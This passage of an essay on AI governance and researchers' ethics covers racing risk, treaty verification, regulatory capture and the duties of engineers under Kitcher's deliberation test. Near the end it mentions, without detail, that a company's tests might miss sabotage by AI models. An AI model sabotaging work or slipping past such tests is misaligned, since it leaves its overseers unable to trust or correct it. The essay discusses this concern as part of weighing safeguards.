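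Now suppose a new safety rule halves the careful company's risk but slows it down. If the rival's chance of winning rises to 30 percent, the overall risk falls to 1.25 percent. If the rival's chance rises to 50 percent, the overall risk increases to 1.75 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the objection depends on how much of its lead the careful company would lose, which experts would also have to forecast.

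Competition can also be a reason for public control. Two companies might each be willing to triple their safety spending if the other did the same, but unwilling to go first. A law that binds both lets them act together, without the competition law problems that a private agreement to slow down might cause. A large market's rules can also bind foreign companies, since any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must follow European rules.

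Countries could go further and bind each other by treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, international inspectors visit private chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining it. An agreement on AI would need to limit something inspectors could check. They could count the chips in a large data centre, but they couldn't easily tell whether a small team had discovered a better way to train a model. So governments could probably enforce a limit on the largest training runs more easily than a limit on what researchers study. Diplomats would negotiate the agreement, so the public would be involved only indirectly.

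Research also moves faster than public deliberation. The American debate about allocating kidneys took ten years, and an AI model can be out of date within a year. But citizens can set a standing rule and review it annually instead of ruling on every experiment. A panel could also meet over several weekends in about three months, the same amount of time the companies in the accord gave themselves to hire an auditor.

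The public might also use its power too readily. In his review of Kitcher's 2001 book, Goodstein writes that our civilisation might end because we stop asking scientific questions for fear of the answers. This is a good reason to keep bans narrow and time-limited, so that their supporters have to make their case again. It is a weaker objection to taxes or audits, which leave people free to ask any question.

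Political capture, in which the people who run a public body come to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to prevent. One warning comes from the Human Genome Project, where James Watson, one of its leaders, argued that 3 percent of the money should go to studying the project's ethical, legal and social effects. According to Carnegie Council, a working group formed to study these effects, but the National Institutes of Health denied it funds and its chair resigned. Officials promised a new structure that never appeared. Kitcher, who was a member of the group, suspects that this kept it from raising issues the project's leaders preferred to avoid.

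Large AI companies might also welcome strict rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for such a "moat". A government may also be too enthusiastic about the technology to oversee it well. Trump has ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House says the new term conveys the technology's promise.

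A government can reduce this danger by separating promotion from oversight. The United States did this with nuclear power in the 1970s, when Congress abolished an agency that had been responsible for both. A citizens' body would also need a budget that the officials it criticised couldn't cut. Even then it might fail, but leaving the decisions to companies doesn't avoid capture, because investors already have more influence over a company than the people its research might harm have.

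### What a researcher owes

While governments argue about the rules, researchers still have to decide what to work on. Kitcher (2024) argues in *The Scientist, Qua Scientist, Is an Ethical Agent* that joining a research enterprise is a moral choice, and that nobody should, for example, help to make chemical weapons or try to show that tobacco is harmless. He also blames the early geneticists who searched for genes for crime and "feeble-mindedness", including those who simply accepted their field's questions. He thinks they should have known better because other people were already protesting.

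Forge (2008), in *Outcomes and Responsibility*, considers the excuse that a scientist who works for a corporation only sells his labour, and that other people decide what to do with it. An AI company's employee might use the same excuse. It might excuse a worker who couldn't have known the purpose of the job, but it is a poor excuse for an engineer who understands what her model could do, has rare skills and could find work elsewhere.

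Kitcher advises researchers to imagine the ideal deliberation as well as they can. A researcher should consider how her work might affect many different lives and whether it would damage any of them. If it would, she should ask whether the people who stand to benefit could convince the potential victims that the work was still worth doing.

Suppose an engineer's job is to make AI agents work for longer without supervision. A small charity that can't afford an accountant might use them to do its accounts, and a criminal might use them to attack a hospital. She imagines the charity's director trying to persuade one of the hospital's patients that the work should go ahead. The patient might agree if the company could reliably detect and stop such attacks, but not if it was still guessing whether it could. The engineer could reach a different answer about a project that only made existing models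 cheaper to run. So Kitcher's test doesn't rule out all capabilities research, but to apply it she has to consider her own project and not just the company's good intentions.

She may reply that if she resigns, the company will replace her. If her replacement would be nearly as good, resigning won't slow the project much, and she will lose the chance to argue for safeguards from inside. This can be a good reason to stay, but only if she does argue for safeguards. Every engineer on the team could also make this argument, even though the project would stop if they all refused.

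It may therefore be more useful to ask what the team owes. In *The Collective Responsibilities of Science*, Politi (2024) observes that individual scientists may have no guidance on how to balance their duty to produce knowledge against their duties to society. He argues that scientists can reconcile these duties collectively, since different groups can have different responsibilities. A capabilities team might agree not to extend how long its agents can work until a separate safety team had tested the current version. The company would find it much harder to replace the whole capabilities team than one engineer who objected alone.

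Some researchers may have a duty to warn the public. Kitcher admires the climate scientist James Hansen, who warned the US Congress about global warming in 1988 and later campaigned for large cuts in fossil fuel use, despite criticism from other scientists. Hansen's evidence was firm, but Kitcher says he would defend him even if it had been inconclusive. An engineer at an AI company who suspects that its tests miss sabotage could follow Hansen's example, though she should say how unsure she is, because a false alarm might make people ignore the next warning.

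Kitcher warns researchers against endlessly questioning their work as well as against continuing it out of unthinking habit, and he praises Alan Turing for putting his own research aside to break German codes during the war. An engineer who can honestly say that the people at risk would accept her project can go ahead with it. If she thinks they would accept it only after the company had a reliable test for sabotage, she should refuse to build the next version until the company has one.
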